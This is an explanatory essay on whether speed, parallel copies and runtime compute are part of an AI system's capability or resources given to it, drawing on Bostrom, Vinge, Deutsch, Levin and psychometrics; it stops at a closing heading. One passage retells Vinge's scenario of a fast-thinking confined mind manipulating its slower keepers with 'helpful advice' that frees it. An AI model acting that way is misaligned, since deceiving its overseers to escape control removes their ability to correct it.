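# Speed, number of copies and runtime compute: part of an AI system's capability, or resources it is given?

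## What are speed, copies and runtime compute?

Speed, number of copies and runtime compute are three quantities that an operator chooses when running a trained AI model. Speed is how much thinking one running copy does per second of clock time. The number of copies is how many run side by side, and runtime compute is the total computation that goes into a task. Raising any of them can let the same trained model achieve more. One could describe the result as a more capable system or as an equally capable system with more resources.

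In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished faster minds and larger groups of minds from better ones. This distinction has more recently become a practical matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier improvements came mostly from bigger models and bigger training runs, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use.

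### How a trained model runs

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, and running the model afterwards does not change them. To run it, an operator loads the weights onto chips and feeds in some text, which software has split into tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The chips use the weights to compute a likely next token. As *High-Throughput LLM inference on Heterogeneous Clusters* (2025) describes, the software then adds this token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a special end token or the output reaches a preset length. Chatbots produce all their text this way, one token at a time, including the long working-out that "reasoning" models write before they answer.

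One running process of this kind is an instance (or copy). The text it works from is its context: the instructions, any documents, and whatever it has written so far. Without additional software, the context is an instance's only memory. Two instances of the same model can work independently on unrelated tasks. When one stops, its context disappears, but the model's weights don't change. Contexts have a maximum length. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives 200,000 tokens as the smallest maximum among its models.

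The loop on its own produces only text. A scaffold is the software around the model that turns some of that text into actions. It runs the commands the model writes, opens web pages, saves notes, and feeds the results back into the context for another turn. A system is a model together with its scaffold, hardware and number of instances. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. People use the word "capability" for both models and systems, which is one source of the confusion discussed below.

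### The three quantities

Speed is the number of tokens per second that one instance produces. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so an instance must produce them in order, which limits how much extra chips can speed it up. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company serves Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, at 70 tokens per second. That is about fifty words per second, far faster than anyone reads.

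The number of instances is a different quantity, and on the same chip it is often much cheaper to raise. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) has figures that explain why. The paper considers a model with 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes, on an Nvidia A100 chip. The chip has to read all 14 gigabytes from memory for every token, and its memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes a second, so a token takes about 7 milliseconds and a single session gets at most about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle something like 10,000 tokens per second, and with only one session to serve they spend most of their time waiting for memory. Operators therefore let one reading of the weights serve many instances at once, a technique called batching. In principle the chip then turns out some seventy times as many tokens, though no single instance goes any faster. (So 10,000 copies of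 a model do not require 10,000 stored files.)

In practice each instance slows down as the batch grows. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026), a paper on the power use of data centres, gives the relation as

total tokens per second = batch size ÷ time between tokens.

As a made-up example, if a chip runs 50 instances that each produce a token every 10 milliseconds, each instance produces 100 tokens per second and the total is 5,000. If the operator puts 200 instances on the same chip and the time per token rises to 25 milliseconds, the total rises to 8,000 tokens per second, but each instance slows to 40. Speed and copies depend on the same hardware, and an operator can trade one for the other by changing the batch size. Erdil's model computes how the cost per token for popular AI models varies with the speed that each instance must reach.

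Runtime compute is the total computation a system uses while running. For a given model, each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so the number of tokens approximates the number of operations, and evaluators commonly set a task's budget in tokens. The approximation is imperfect, and some budgets weight tokens by type. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can package their own skills as cheap software, counts each token the model writes as two tokens of fresh input, and each input token that the hardware has already processed and stored as a tenth of one.

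Ignoring these refinements, total tokens equal speed times number of instances times clock time. An operator can reach the same total with one long chain of steps (serial compute) or many separate short runs (parallel compute), but the two may not be equally useful. The equation also means that the effect of speed depends on whether a run is limited by time or by tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that generating tokens faster allows more reasoning in the same amount of time. This is true under a time limit, but under a token limit faster hardware only ends the run sooner. The tests in *Agent in a Bottle* have limits of both 10 hours and 5 million tokens, so faster chips would help an agent there only until it reached the token limit.

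### One set of weights, four ways to run it

A single model could be run in four configurations: (a) once, with a ten-minute limit; (b) once, with a thousand times the token budget; (c) as 10,000 instances, each with the ten-minute limit; or (d) once, for ten minutes, on hardware ten times as fast. The calculations below assume that the ordinary speed is Erdil's 70 tokens per second.

| Configuration | Speed of each instance | Instances | Clock time | Total tokens |
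|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) ten-minute limit | 70 per second | 1 | 10 minutes | 42,000 |
| (b) a thousand times the budget | 70 per second | 1 | about 7 days | 42 million |
| (c) 10,000 instances | 70 per second | 10,000 | 10 minutes | 420 million |
| (d) hardware ten times as fast | 700 per second | 1 | 10 minutes | 420,000 |

The weights are the same in every row, but what the system gets done varies, and the best configuration depends on the job. Suppose the model is good enough to do each of the following jobs if it gets the tokens it needs.

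A proof takes 200,000 tokens of reasoning, and each step depends on the one before. Configurations (a) and (c) run out of time. Configuration (c) has ten times as many tokens in total as (b), but no single instance gets more than 42,000, and the work can't be split between instances. Configuration (b) finishes in about 48 minutes and (d) in under five.

If the job is instead to check 10,000 contracts at 30,000 tokens each, configuration (c) finishes in a little over seven minutes. Configuration (b) checks 1,400 in its full week, (d) checks 14 in its ten minutes, and (a) checks one.

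Finally, an opponent in a negotiation wants an answer within a minute, and a good answer takes 20,000 tokens of thought. Only (d) can produce one in time, because in the other three configurations an instance produces 4,200 tokens in a minute, however many other copies are running and however large its budget.

Two people can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the model's capability has changed in any of these cases. Someone who thinks capability resides in the weights will say it hasn't changed in any of them, while someone who uses "capability" to mean what the model can get done by the deadline will say it has changed in several, and which ones will depend on the job.

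Two complications are hiding in the example. A run of 42 million tokens is more than two hundred times longer than a 200,000-token context, so configuration (b) cannot work by budget alone. McFadyen and colleagues handle this with what they call context compaction: once the context passes 130,000 tokens, the model writes a summary, and the summary replaces the earlier turns. Anyone who runs (b) has therefore changed the scaffold too. (The factor of a thousand is large but not fanciful. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the same team went from a typical published budget of 16,000 tokens to 10 million, about 600 times as much.)

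The other complication is that (d), as described, has ten times the runtime compute of (a) as well as ten times the speed, because the limit is on time rather than tokens. If (d) were limited to 42,000 tokens instead, it would do exactly the same work as (a), in one minute. Anyone arguing about whether speed adds to capability needs to specify which version of (d) they mean.

### Skill, operating theatre, hours

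In ordinary terms, a capability is what someone can do if they try. An affordance is an outside opportunity to act, such as a tool or a door they have the key to. A resource is a supply that somebody else can increase or reduce without changing the person who uses it.

A surgeon who can perform a heart bypass still has that skill when she is at home. The operating theatre is an affordance, something she needs in order to use the skill. Hours on the schedule are a resource and, for the hospital, so are more surgeons. If it hires ten more, it will do more bypasses a week, but none of the surgeons will have become more skilled. So far the comparison favours the view that (b) and (c) add resources and leave capability unchanged.

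The comparison settles less than it seems to, though, because when we say "she can perform a bypass," we assume she has the hours it takes. She could not do it in ten minutes, and if she needed three weeks, most people would say she could not do it at all. Human bodies and working days set a usual amount of time for a job, and we assume that amount when we talk about skill. A language model has no usual amount; it can be given ten minutes or seven days. McFadyen and colleagues similarly liken testing a model with one small budget to judging a human expert under severe time pressure, since the model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

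The comparison is weakest for speed. A hospital cannot buy its surgeon a nervous system that runs ten times as fast, so nobody has had to decide whether the extra speed would count as equipment or talent.

Published definitions do not agree either. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The answer depends mostly on what counts as a condition. The same glossary defines inference-time scaling as improving a system's capabilities by providing more computation while it runs, and by that wording configuration (b) has a greater capability than (a).

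*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of capabilities. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has, and its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. The paper gives the example of a chatbot saved in cold storage, which cannot chat until somebody loads it but still has chatting among its absolute capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies the idea to a system that cannot use whatever email skills it has because it lacks access to a mail server.

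A model in cold storage has no instances, no speed and no token budget. If it still has its absolute capabilities, it is hard to see how (a) to (d) could differ in theirs. But Sharkey and colleagues hold that a different prompt can change a system's absolute capabilities while the weights stay constant, so they do not simply equate capability with weights. They list creating new instances among the things a system might need human permission to do, which puts copies under affordances. Their four headings for affordances (how widely a system is distributed; its interfaces and scaffolding; whether it trains online; its guardrails) do not include speed or a token budget.

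In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from claims such as "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam". On their account, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", which leaves open how long a try may last. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. This helps with (c), because "the company can check 10,000 contracts in ten minutes with this model" may be true of the company without attributing any new ability to the model.

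The choice of word matters in practice because capabilities and resources change in different ways. To change a capability in the narrow sense, a developer has to retrain the model, which produces new weights that evaluators can ask to test. A resource can grow when someone buys chips or edits one line in a settings file, months after the safety tests are over and with no new model to examine. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing every proposed change in a system's affordances, and *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), from Apollo Research, where they work, lists public release and internet access as examples. Their rule would also cover an operator who moves from (a) to (b) only if a token budget counts as an affordance.

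## What are Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, and does quality reduce to speed?

In *Superintelligence*, written before token budgets existed, Bostrom counted speed and numbers as kinds of intelligence, unlike the auditors. In chapter 3, he loosely defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. He then describes three ways an intellect could do this: being faster, having many members, or being better at thinking.

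### The three definitions

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are roughly right, since four hours at the lower speed equal about four and a half years of non-stop thinking, and eight hours at the higher speed equal about nine hundred years.

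*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage from Bostrom in which a friend drops a teacup, and the emulation has time to order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the old one lands. Bostrom says the fall would seem to last several hours, but a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so about an hour is more accurate. He adds in an endnote that if the emulation's memory has a fixed size, at some point it must forget one thing for each new thing it learns, so its knowledge may not keep growing through a thousand years of thinking.

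A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform every cognitive system that exists today. Companies and whole countries count as cognitive systems here, so the bar is high. Bostrom says that a 50% increase in the world's population would fall far short of it. His extreme case is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population. If there is one Newton or Einstein for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Running one emulation on many processors in parallel might make it a speed superintelligence, but not a collective one, because it would still be a single mind.

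Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that this is murky, since nobody has met such a mind, so he compares humans with other animals. Some large animals, such as elephants and whales, probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do. Ants live in well-ordered societies, and humans have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. None of these animals has come near human language or long-term planning, so he concludes that the difference lies in how the human brain is built. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above these animals. His other example is people with congenital amusia, who can't hum a simple tune although most of their other abilities are normal. They lack some specialised circuitry rather than general brainpower, and there may be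 other circuits that no human has.

The definition of quality includes a minimum speed. A machine that had profound thoughts but needed a century for each would not qualify as any of the three forms. Bostrom's forms cover speed and copies, but none is specifically for runtime compute, so none fits configuration (b) in the earlier example, the single copy at ordinary speed with a thousand times the token budget.

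### What each form can reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by their indirect and direct reach. Indirect reach is what a form could eventually achieve, including by building something better than itself. All three have the same indirect reach because each could in time build the other two. Present-day humanity has it too, if it ever manages to build any of them. Direct reach covers the tasks a form can do itself, and Bostrom doubts that the forms have a definite ranking by this measure. Other things being equal, speed is best for a long series of steps that must be done in order. A collective does well on tasks that split into parts or need many different skills and points of view.

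Bostrom calls quality the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the others' direct reach. These problems have many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately. One genius, Proust, wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hacks could produce its equal. He thinks a loosely organised collective would fail at some of these problems, but leaves open whether a speed superintelligence would too.

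Bostrom goes on to list the advantages that digital minds could have over brains. His figures for hardware, from 2014, are these:

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of the basic elements | about 200 per second | about 2 billion per second |
| Signal speed | up to 120 metres per second | up to 300 million metres per second |
| Largest volume with a round trip under 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about a dwarf planet |
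| Number of elements | just under 100 billion neurons | no limit except very high physical ones |
| Working memory | four or five chunks of information | probably much larger |

The volumes follow from the signal speeds. A nerve signal covers 0.6 metres in 5 milliseconds, half of the round trip, and a sphere 0.6 metres across holds about 0.11 cubic metres. (For the machine, Bostrom assumes signals at 70% of the speed of light.)

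The ten-million-fold gap in the first row is between the speeds of individual components, so it doesn't measure the difference in speed between minds. Nvidia's A100 chip also runs at more than a billion cycles per second, but a single session with a modest language model gets at most about 145 tokens per second from it, as we saw.

On the software side, engineers can edit a digital mind far more easily than a brain, and add modules for new kinds of thinking. They can also copy it, and Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, to avoid much of the friction of human organisations. A billion copies could pool their memories every hour if they all used the same storage format.

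In ordinary speech, more memory, more hardware and more copies are resources. Bostrom treats them all as sources of intelligence, not as mere resources given to an unchanged mind. But all three of his definitions describe a kind of *system*, and a system includes its hardware and its number of instances. If the operator adds 10,000 copies, the result is a different system, and Bostrom can call it more intelligent without implying anything about the weights. Someone who thinks that capability belongs to the weights could therefore accept the whole chapter.

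In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom said that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects. By 2014 he counted MegaEarth as a superintelligence, although it isn't an intellect either.

### Faster against better, before and after Bostrom

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, had already separated faster minds from better ones. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, came to the distinction by asking whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He imagines a person confined to a house with limited data access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, he argues, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" for the masters that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

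Vinge calls a mind of this kind weakly superhuman, though its speed alone lets it escape. Strong superhumanity would take more than a higher clock speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running very fast and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours.

Nobody has done this experiment, so the dog example is an appeal to intuition. It's a good one, and I think most readers will agree because it is easy to see what goes wrong.

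On this view, speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do. More time gives the dog more of the experiences it already has, which it cannot turn into anything else. Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

Bostrom's second form, collective superintelligence, has no clear place in Vinge's scheme. Vinge expects strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves and to communicate far faster than speech allows. Bostrom would classify much of this as copying and memory sharing.

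Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, compares the collective form with speed. She points out that a baker can get better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes, and a collective looks to her more like a means to these ends than a separate way of being better. A collective can use its numbers only on tasks that split into parallel parts, its members lose time communicating, and it can't finish a single piece of work as quickly as a comparable fast mind. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit faster than one. So it seems that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well.

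A standard reason to believe this comes from computing. A processor that runs ten times as fast can do the work of ten ordinary ones by taking their jobs in turn, if it has enough memory to hold the unfinished ones. Ten ordinary processors can't match the fast one on a job that can't be divided. In the earlier example, one instance at 10,000 times the ordinary speed would check the 10,000 contracts in the same seven minutes as 10,000 copies. It would also finish the 200,000-token proof in under a third of a second, while the copies could not finish it in ten minutes.

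Grace can think of one exception, which is diversity. Groups often get more productive thinking done than one person could because their members have different knowledge and approaches. She doubts that this advantage belongs to collectives in general, since a single fast system could take different approaches at different times. Her answer works for approaches but is weaker for knowledge, because the fast system would have to learn and store everything the group's members know. The exception matters less when the members are copies of one model, since they all start with the same knowledge, though how much teams of AI agents gain in practice is an empirical question.

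Using the word "comparable" also assumes that a tenfold speed-up is available wherever ten copies are. On present chips, it usually isn't, because of batching.

In the discussion under the post, one participant argued against MegaEarth, noting that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, while today's far larger population has not produced a thousand recognised Mozarts. This participant also counted significant advances per scientist and found that they fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last. The count was unpublished, and another participant pointed out that several explanations fit it equally well. Still, the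 count is a reason not to assume that a million times as many people would make a million times as many discoveries.

### The argument that quality is only speed and memory

Bostrom raises the most serious objection to his third form in an endnote. It starts from the Turing machine, a simple model of computation. The machine reads one symbol on a long tape, looks up what to do in a finite table of rules, writes a symbol, moves one place left or right, and repeats. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which almost all computer scientists accept, Turing machines can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. Some of them are universal, meaning they can run any other machine's program once it is written on the tape.

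A person with a pencil can follow a table of rules too. So if a superintelligence's thinking is a computation, a person with unlimited paper and time could work through every step and reach the same answers. One question in the reading group was whether a quality superintelligence is then anything more than a radically faster human.

The physicist David Deutsch takes a stronger view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that we can in principle understand anything that any other mind could. He argues that an idea could be beyond us only because it takes too many steps or too much memory, and we already use paper and computers to add speed and memory. For Deutsch, supposing that some ideas would stay out of reach even with this help amounts to supposing that the world is not explicable. On his view, a superintelligence could therefore differ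 from us in speed and memory but not in kind.

Deutsch's claim goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis implies that a person could *execute* any program, but not that they could come up with the program or understand what it was doing.

### Who has the program?

Suppose that somebody prints out the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B and gives them to a clerk who knows no Chinese, along with instructions for the arithmetic and a question in Chinese. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so at one operation per second, without sleep, the clerk produces a token about every 4,400 years. If the clerk makes no mistakes, the answer will be as good as the model's, and the clerk will not be able to read it. (The philosopher John Searle used a similar story in 1980 to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. The point here is narrower.)

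If we swap the printout for the weights of a worse model of the same size, the clerk works exactly as fast as before but the answers get worse, because their quality depends on the printout. Universality means that it doesn't matter who or what carries out the steps, but some programs are still better than others. A human who executes a superintelligence's program is serving as slow hardware for it.

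A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* made the same point with the example of a monkey given an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey would know that it wants unlimited bananas but have no idea how to use the computer to get them. Another participant distinguished an agent that could do any intellectual task if it followed the right procedure from one that can work out for itself which procedure to follow.

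Deutsch would presumably answer that people, unlike monkeys, can work it out. Perhaps they can, given enough time, but then the important question is how much time they would need.

Take a lock with *n* on–off switches that opens at only one setting. Somebody who tries every setting may need 2ⁿ attempts. With time for *T* attempts, they can be sure of opening any lock with up to log₂ *T* switches. If they become *s* times as fast, the limit rises to

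log₂(*sT*) = log₂ *T* + log₂ *s*.

For a speed-up of a million, log₂ *s* is about 20, so someone who could manage 40 switches can now manage only 60. Now suppose that each switch clicks faintly when it is in the right position, and that a second person notices. That person can open a lock with 1,000 switches in at most 1,000 moves, while trying every setting would take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰¹. No physically possible speed-up could close that gap. The difference between the two people can be described as a number of steps, but it also determines whether they ever open the lock.

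The example assumes there is a click to notice, which gives the cleverer mind a shortcut. If a problem has no shortcut, cleverness doesn't help and the faster mind solves it first. For many important problems, nobody has proved whether a shortcut exists.

### Where the two do trade

Many gaps in quality are smaller than that, and speed can make up for them. One participant gave the example of replacing a search method that takes about *n*² steps with one that takes about *n* log *n*. For a million items, that is a trillion steps against some 20 million, so a computer 50,000 times as fast could use the worse method and finish at the same time. Calling the better method faster or smarter is then largely a matter of taste. The same participant noted that running more trials of an experiment can reduce its error rate, so speed can produce what looks like quality.

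Human error is a similar case. Another participant, who had emulated a Turing machine in a class, concluded that even a massive team of people would struggle to do it. If a person gets 5% of steps wrong, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is about 0.6%. But if the mistakes are independent, the person can repeat each step several times and take the majority answer, which makes the work slower but not impossible.

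Working memory may be another. A participant suggested that ours is small because a larger one would take so much computation to use. If a mind tries every ordering of the items it is holding, going from five items to nine multiplies the work by about 3,000. On that speculative account, a much faster brain could hold more in mind at once and might grasp relationships that we can only work through slowly, which is close to what Bostrom means by quality.

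One reply in the discussion suggested distinguishing speed from quality by how the time needed for a task changes. As a system gets steadily faster, the time it needs for any fixed task falls steadily. As its quality improves, the time for certain tasks can drop suddenly, because a better algorithm can reach a standard of solution that the old one almost never could. This seems to describe correctly how each kind of progress would look from outside, although a sudden drop could also happen because someone gave the system a good program.

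### What animals can tell us

The animal cases are better evidence that quality is separate, but part of our lead over other animals may be collective, because humans inherit language and tools from earlier generations. Bostrom cites isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who have fully human minds without a large society around them, although he concedes in an endnote that even they may draw on the work of all their ancestors. The trained chimpanzees are harder to explain this way. Their human teachers gave them some access to what humans have accumulated, and they still didn't learn what a child learns.

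Deutsch can accept all of this. He thinks people are above a threshold that other animals are below, and that minds above it differ only in speed and memory. On that view, Vinge is right about the dog, but Bostrom is wrong to extrapolate from elephants and humans to something as far above us as we are above elephants. The animal evidence can't settle this disagreement, because none of it comes from minds above the human level.

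But the threshold may not matter much in practice. Bostrom replies to the universality argument that we should ask what a system can achieve with finite memory and in a reasonable time. He writes that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine but would presumably never come up with general relativity. That person is above Deutsch's threshold, yet it would be odd to say they have the same capability as Einstein.

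Whether speeding up the clerk with the printout makes it possible to answer questions in Chinese depends on how long the person asking thinks it is reasonable to wait. If the clerk worked 10,000 times faster, each token would take a little over five months. At a million times human speed, a token would take about a day and a half, and a short reply of a hundred tokens would take five or six months.

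## Can a capability be defined without a time and compute budget?

It is hard to say what any system can do without also saying how much time or computation it gets, and the clerk with the printout is an extreme case of this.

### Guessing with a checker

Suppose someone locks a file with a password of eight lowercase letters, and a simple program tries every combination in turn. At a million guesses a second (a made-up rate), the program can try all 26⁸ combinations, about 209 billion, in 58 hours, without any information about the file or its owner. The same program would also eventually find a password of twelve characters, each one of the 95 on a standard keyboard, but it could take up to 17 billion years.

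The program needs a checker, which here is the lock. Many harder tasks have one too. Software can check a formal proof line by line, and a programmer can run tests on code.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes an extreme case, an imaginary model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely. If it has 100,000 tokens to choose from and only one 200-token proof is acceptable, each attempt succeeds with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But with a proof checker and no limit on attempts, both UNIFORM and the best model in the world would eventually print the proof.

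The natural reply is that a capability requires reliable success, which rules out lucky guesses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, sorts tasks in this way by the probability that a model answers correctly. On some tasks the probability is practically zero, on some it is above a chosen level that counts as reliable, and the rest lie in between. With a checker, however, repetition turns a low probability into a high one. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

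1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts. With enough attempts, any success rate above zero will pass any reliability threshold below 100%, so the threshold has no effect unless the number of attempts is limited. The paper does define solvability "under a computational budget constraint".

The whole argument has four steps:

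1. If computation is unlimited, any system that could produce the right answer by chance, and can check it, will produce it sooner or later.
2. All such systems can therefore do the same checkable tasks, and none is more capable than another.
3. If there is no computation at all, no system can do anything, and again they are all equal.
4. So the systems differ only at budgets in between, and anyone who calls one of them more capable has such a budget in mind, or a range of them, whether they state it or not.

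### Levin's universal search

Guessing answers is a crude method, and in the early 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin found a much better one, which is to guess *programs*. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes how it works. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they output. A program that is *l* bits long gets a share of 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so short programs get the most. If some program of *l* bits can find and check the answer in *T* steps, then Levin search finds an answer in at most

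2ˡ × *T* steps.

If a 30-bit program can solve a problem, Levin search takes about a billion times as long as that program would need by itself. This factor stays the same however large the problem gets. Theorists often ignore constant factors, and by that convention no system will ever beat Levin search at problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, even though the method can be described on one page.

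The 14-gigabyte model from the earlier example is 112 billion bits long, so Levin search could take up to 2 to the power of 112 billion times as long to reach the same answers. That constant has some 34 billion digits, though a shorter program might do the same work, which would make the true delay smaller. The model's advantage over Levin search is that it avoids this delay, and a definition of capability without a time and compute budget leaves that advantage out.

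Levin's *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* also gives a formula for how hard an answer is to find. For each program that produces the answer, one adds its length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, including the time to check the answer. The difficulty is the smallest such sum. Making a program ten bits longer therefore lowers the sum if it cuts the running time by a factor of more than 1,024. The formula combines what a system knows and how long it runs into a single measure of difficulty.

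Levin doubts that the constants have to be huge. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He therefore suspects that we have some efficient, general method of guessing built in. He describes this as a feeling, and the mathematical question is open.

The argument assumes a fast checker, though, and not every task has one. Hutter's own algorithm works without a checker. It searches through proofs that a program is correct, and runs the fastest program it has found so far. It takes at most about five times as long as the best program with a proof, plus some overheads that he calls tremendous. But he says it doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and writing a good novel is one of those. UNIFORM would eventually print a good novel among a vast amount of rubbish, but couldn't pick it out. Guessing also fails, at any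 speed, on a lock that shuts permanently after three wrong guesses. For tasks like these, the first two steps fail and unlimited computation does not make all systems equal. The third step still holds, since even a great novelist needs time to write.

### All the time anyone needs

Psychologists had already faced the same problem in testing people. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* explains their usual distinction between power tests and speed tests. In a power test, people get enough time for every question and are scored on their correct answers. In a speed test, the questions are easy but there are too many to finish, and the score is the number completed. Most real tests combine the two.

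In 1937, the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone described the limiting case of the power test. He defined a person's ability at a kind of task as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of success "in infinite time" (quoted in Tijmstra and Bolsinova, *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, 2018).

Taken literally, a definition that allows unlimited time fails for every task whose answers can be checked, since anyone could, for example, find a password by trying them all. The definition works for people because, as Tijmstra and Bolsinova explain, working more slowly eventually stops raising a person's performance, so an examiner only has to allow enough time to reach that point. A language model may have no such point within any budget that evaluators can provide. If they stop while the score is still rising, they have given the model a speeded test, in which the time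 limit affects the score, perhaps without meaning to.

Tijmstra and Bolsinova think that examiners should include the time limit in the definition of the ability a timed test measures. That ability is then performance at an intended pace, for example the pace at which a person has a 90% chance of finishing. Without a pace, the definition is incomplete, because people can rank differently under a generous limit than under a tight one.

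They give an example that carries over to AI quite directly. Three people with the same ability at every pace take a test of 20 equal questions. The first paces herself and answers them all. The second works slowly, notices after nine questions that 90% of the time has gone, and rushes through the other eleven. The third answers ten slowly and leaves ten blank. If the examiner ignores the blanks, the third person looks best, because she worked slowly and carefully on every question she answered. If blanks count as wrong, she loses half the marks.

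An AI evaluator has the same choice when a run hits its token limit before the model has answered. Counting the run as a failure makes sense if the evaluator is measuring what the model can do within that limit, but the run provides very little evidence about what the model could do with ample time.

### Scores that count the clock

Another approach is to include time in the score. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* describes an early theory in which speed is one of three elements of intelligence, so if two people answer the same questions correctly, the faster one is more intelligent. Time limits became a regular part of testing with the group tests of the 1910s, such as the US Army's Alpha and Beta, arguably more for convenience than for theoretical reasons.

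In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to design one test for any animal or machine, however fast or slow. The examinee collects rewards by acting in a series of artificial environments, which become more complex and last longer if it does well. The test uses real time, and the examiner can stop it at any point, though a longer test gives a better estimate.

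They handle guessing by balancing the rewards so that a random agent's expected total is zero. UNIFORM would therefore gain nothing from making a million random moves a second, and penalties for errors serve the same purpose as a limit on attempts. But an agent that learns as it goes will get further in the same time on a faster chip, so its score depends partly on the hardware the operator has bought.

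Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make this objection to response times in general. Among people, the time taken to answer carries information about how they think. For most AI systems it depends mainly on hardware, batching and network delays. They suggest measuring the computation that a system spends instead, and adapt a standard formula from psychology:

log *T* = *τ* + *φζ* + *βZ* + *ε*.

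Here *T* is the time or computation a model uses on a question, and *τ* is how much effort the question tends to require. *ζ* is the model's general tendency to deliberate, and *φ* is how strongly the question brings out that tendency. *Z* covers hardware, batch size and server load, *β* is the size of their effects, and *ε* is random noise.

Giving the hardware its own term lets an evaluator subtract its effect. This removes speed as a nuisance variable and keeps runtime compute as information about the system. But the formula describes only how much compute a system tends to use, and finding out how much better it would do with more would require another measurement.

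### Efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is not a measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. The paper introduced ARC, a test made of small puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has only a few worked examples, and the test-taker gets three attempts at an answer, so blind guessing is very unlikely to work.

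These limits are also budgets, but for examples and attempts. Chollet's definition does not count computation, though he says one could add efficiency in computation, time and energy. A system that spent a year on each puzzle could therefore do as well by his definition as one that spent a second.

Including computation in a measure of capability is difficult. If we divide the score by the cost, a program that solves 1% of tasks for a hundredth of a cent each gets 10,000 points per dollar, while a system that solves 90% for a dollar each gets 90. Hardly anyone would call the first one more capable. It makes more sense to choose a standard, such as 60% of tasks solved, and compare what each system costs to reach it. This avoids stating a budget, but the choice of standard affects the ranking much as the choice of budget would.

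### What does "if it tried" hold fixed?

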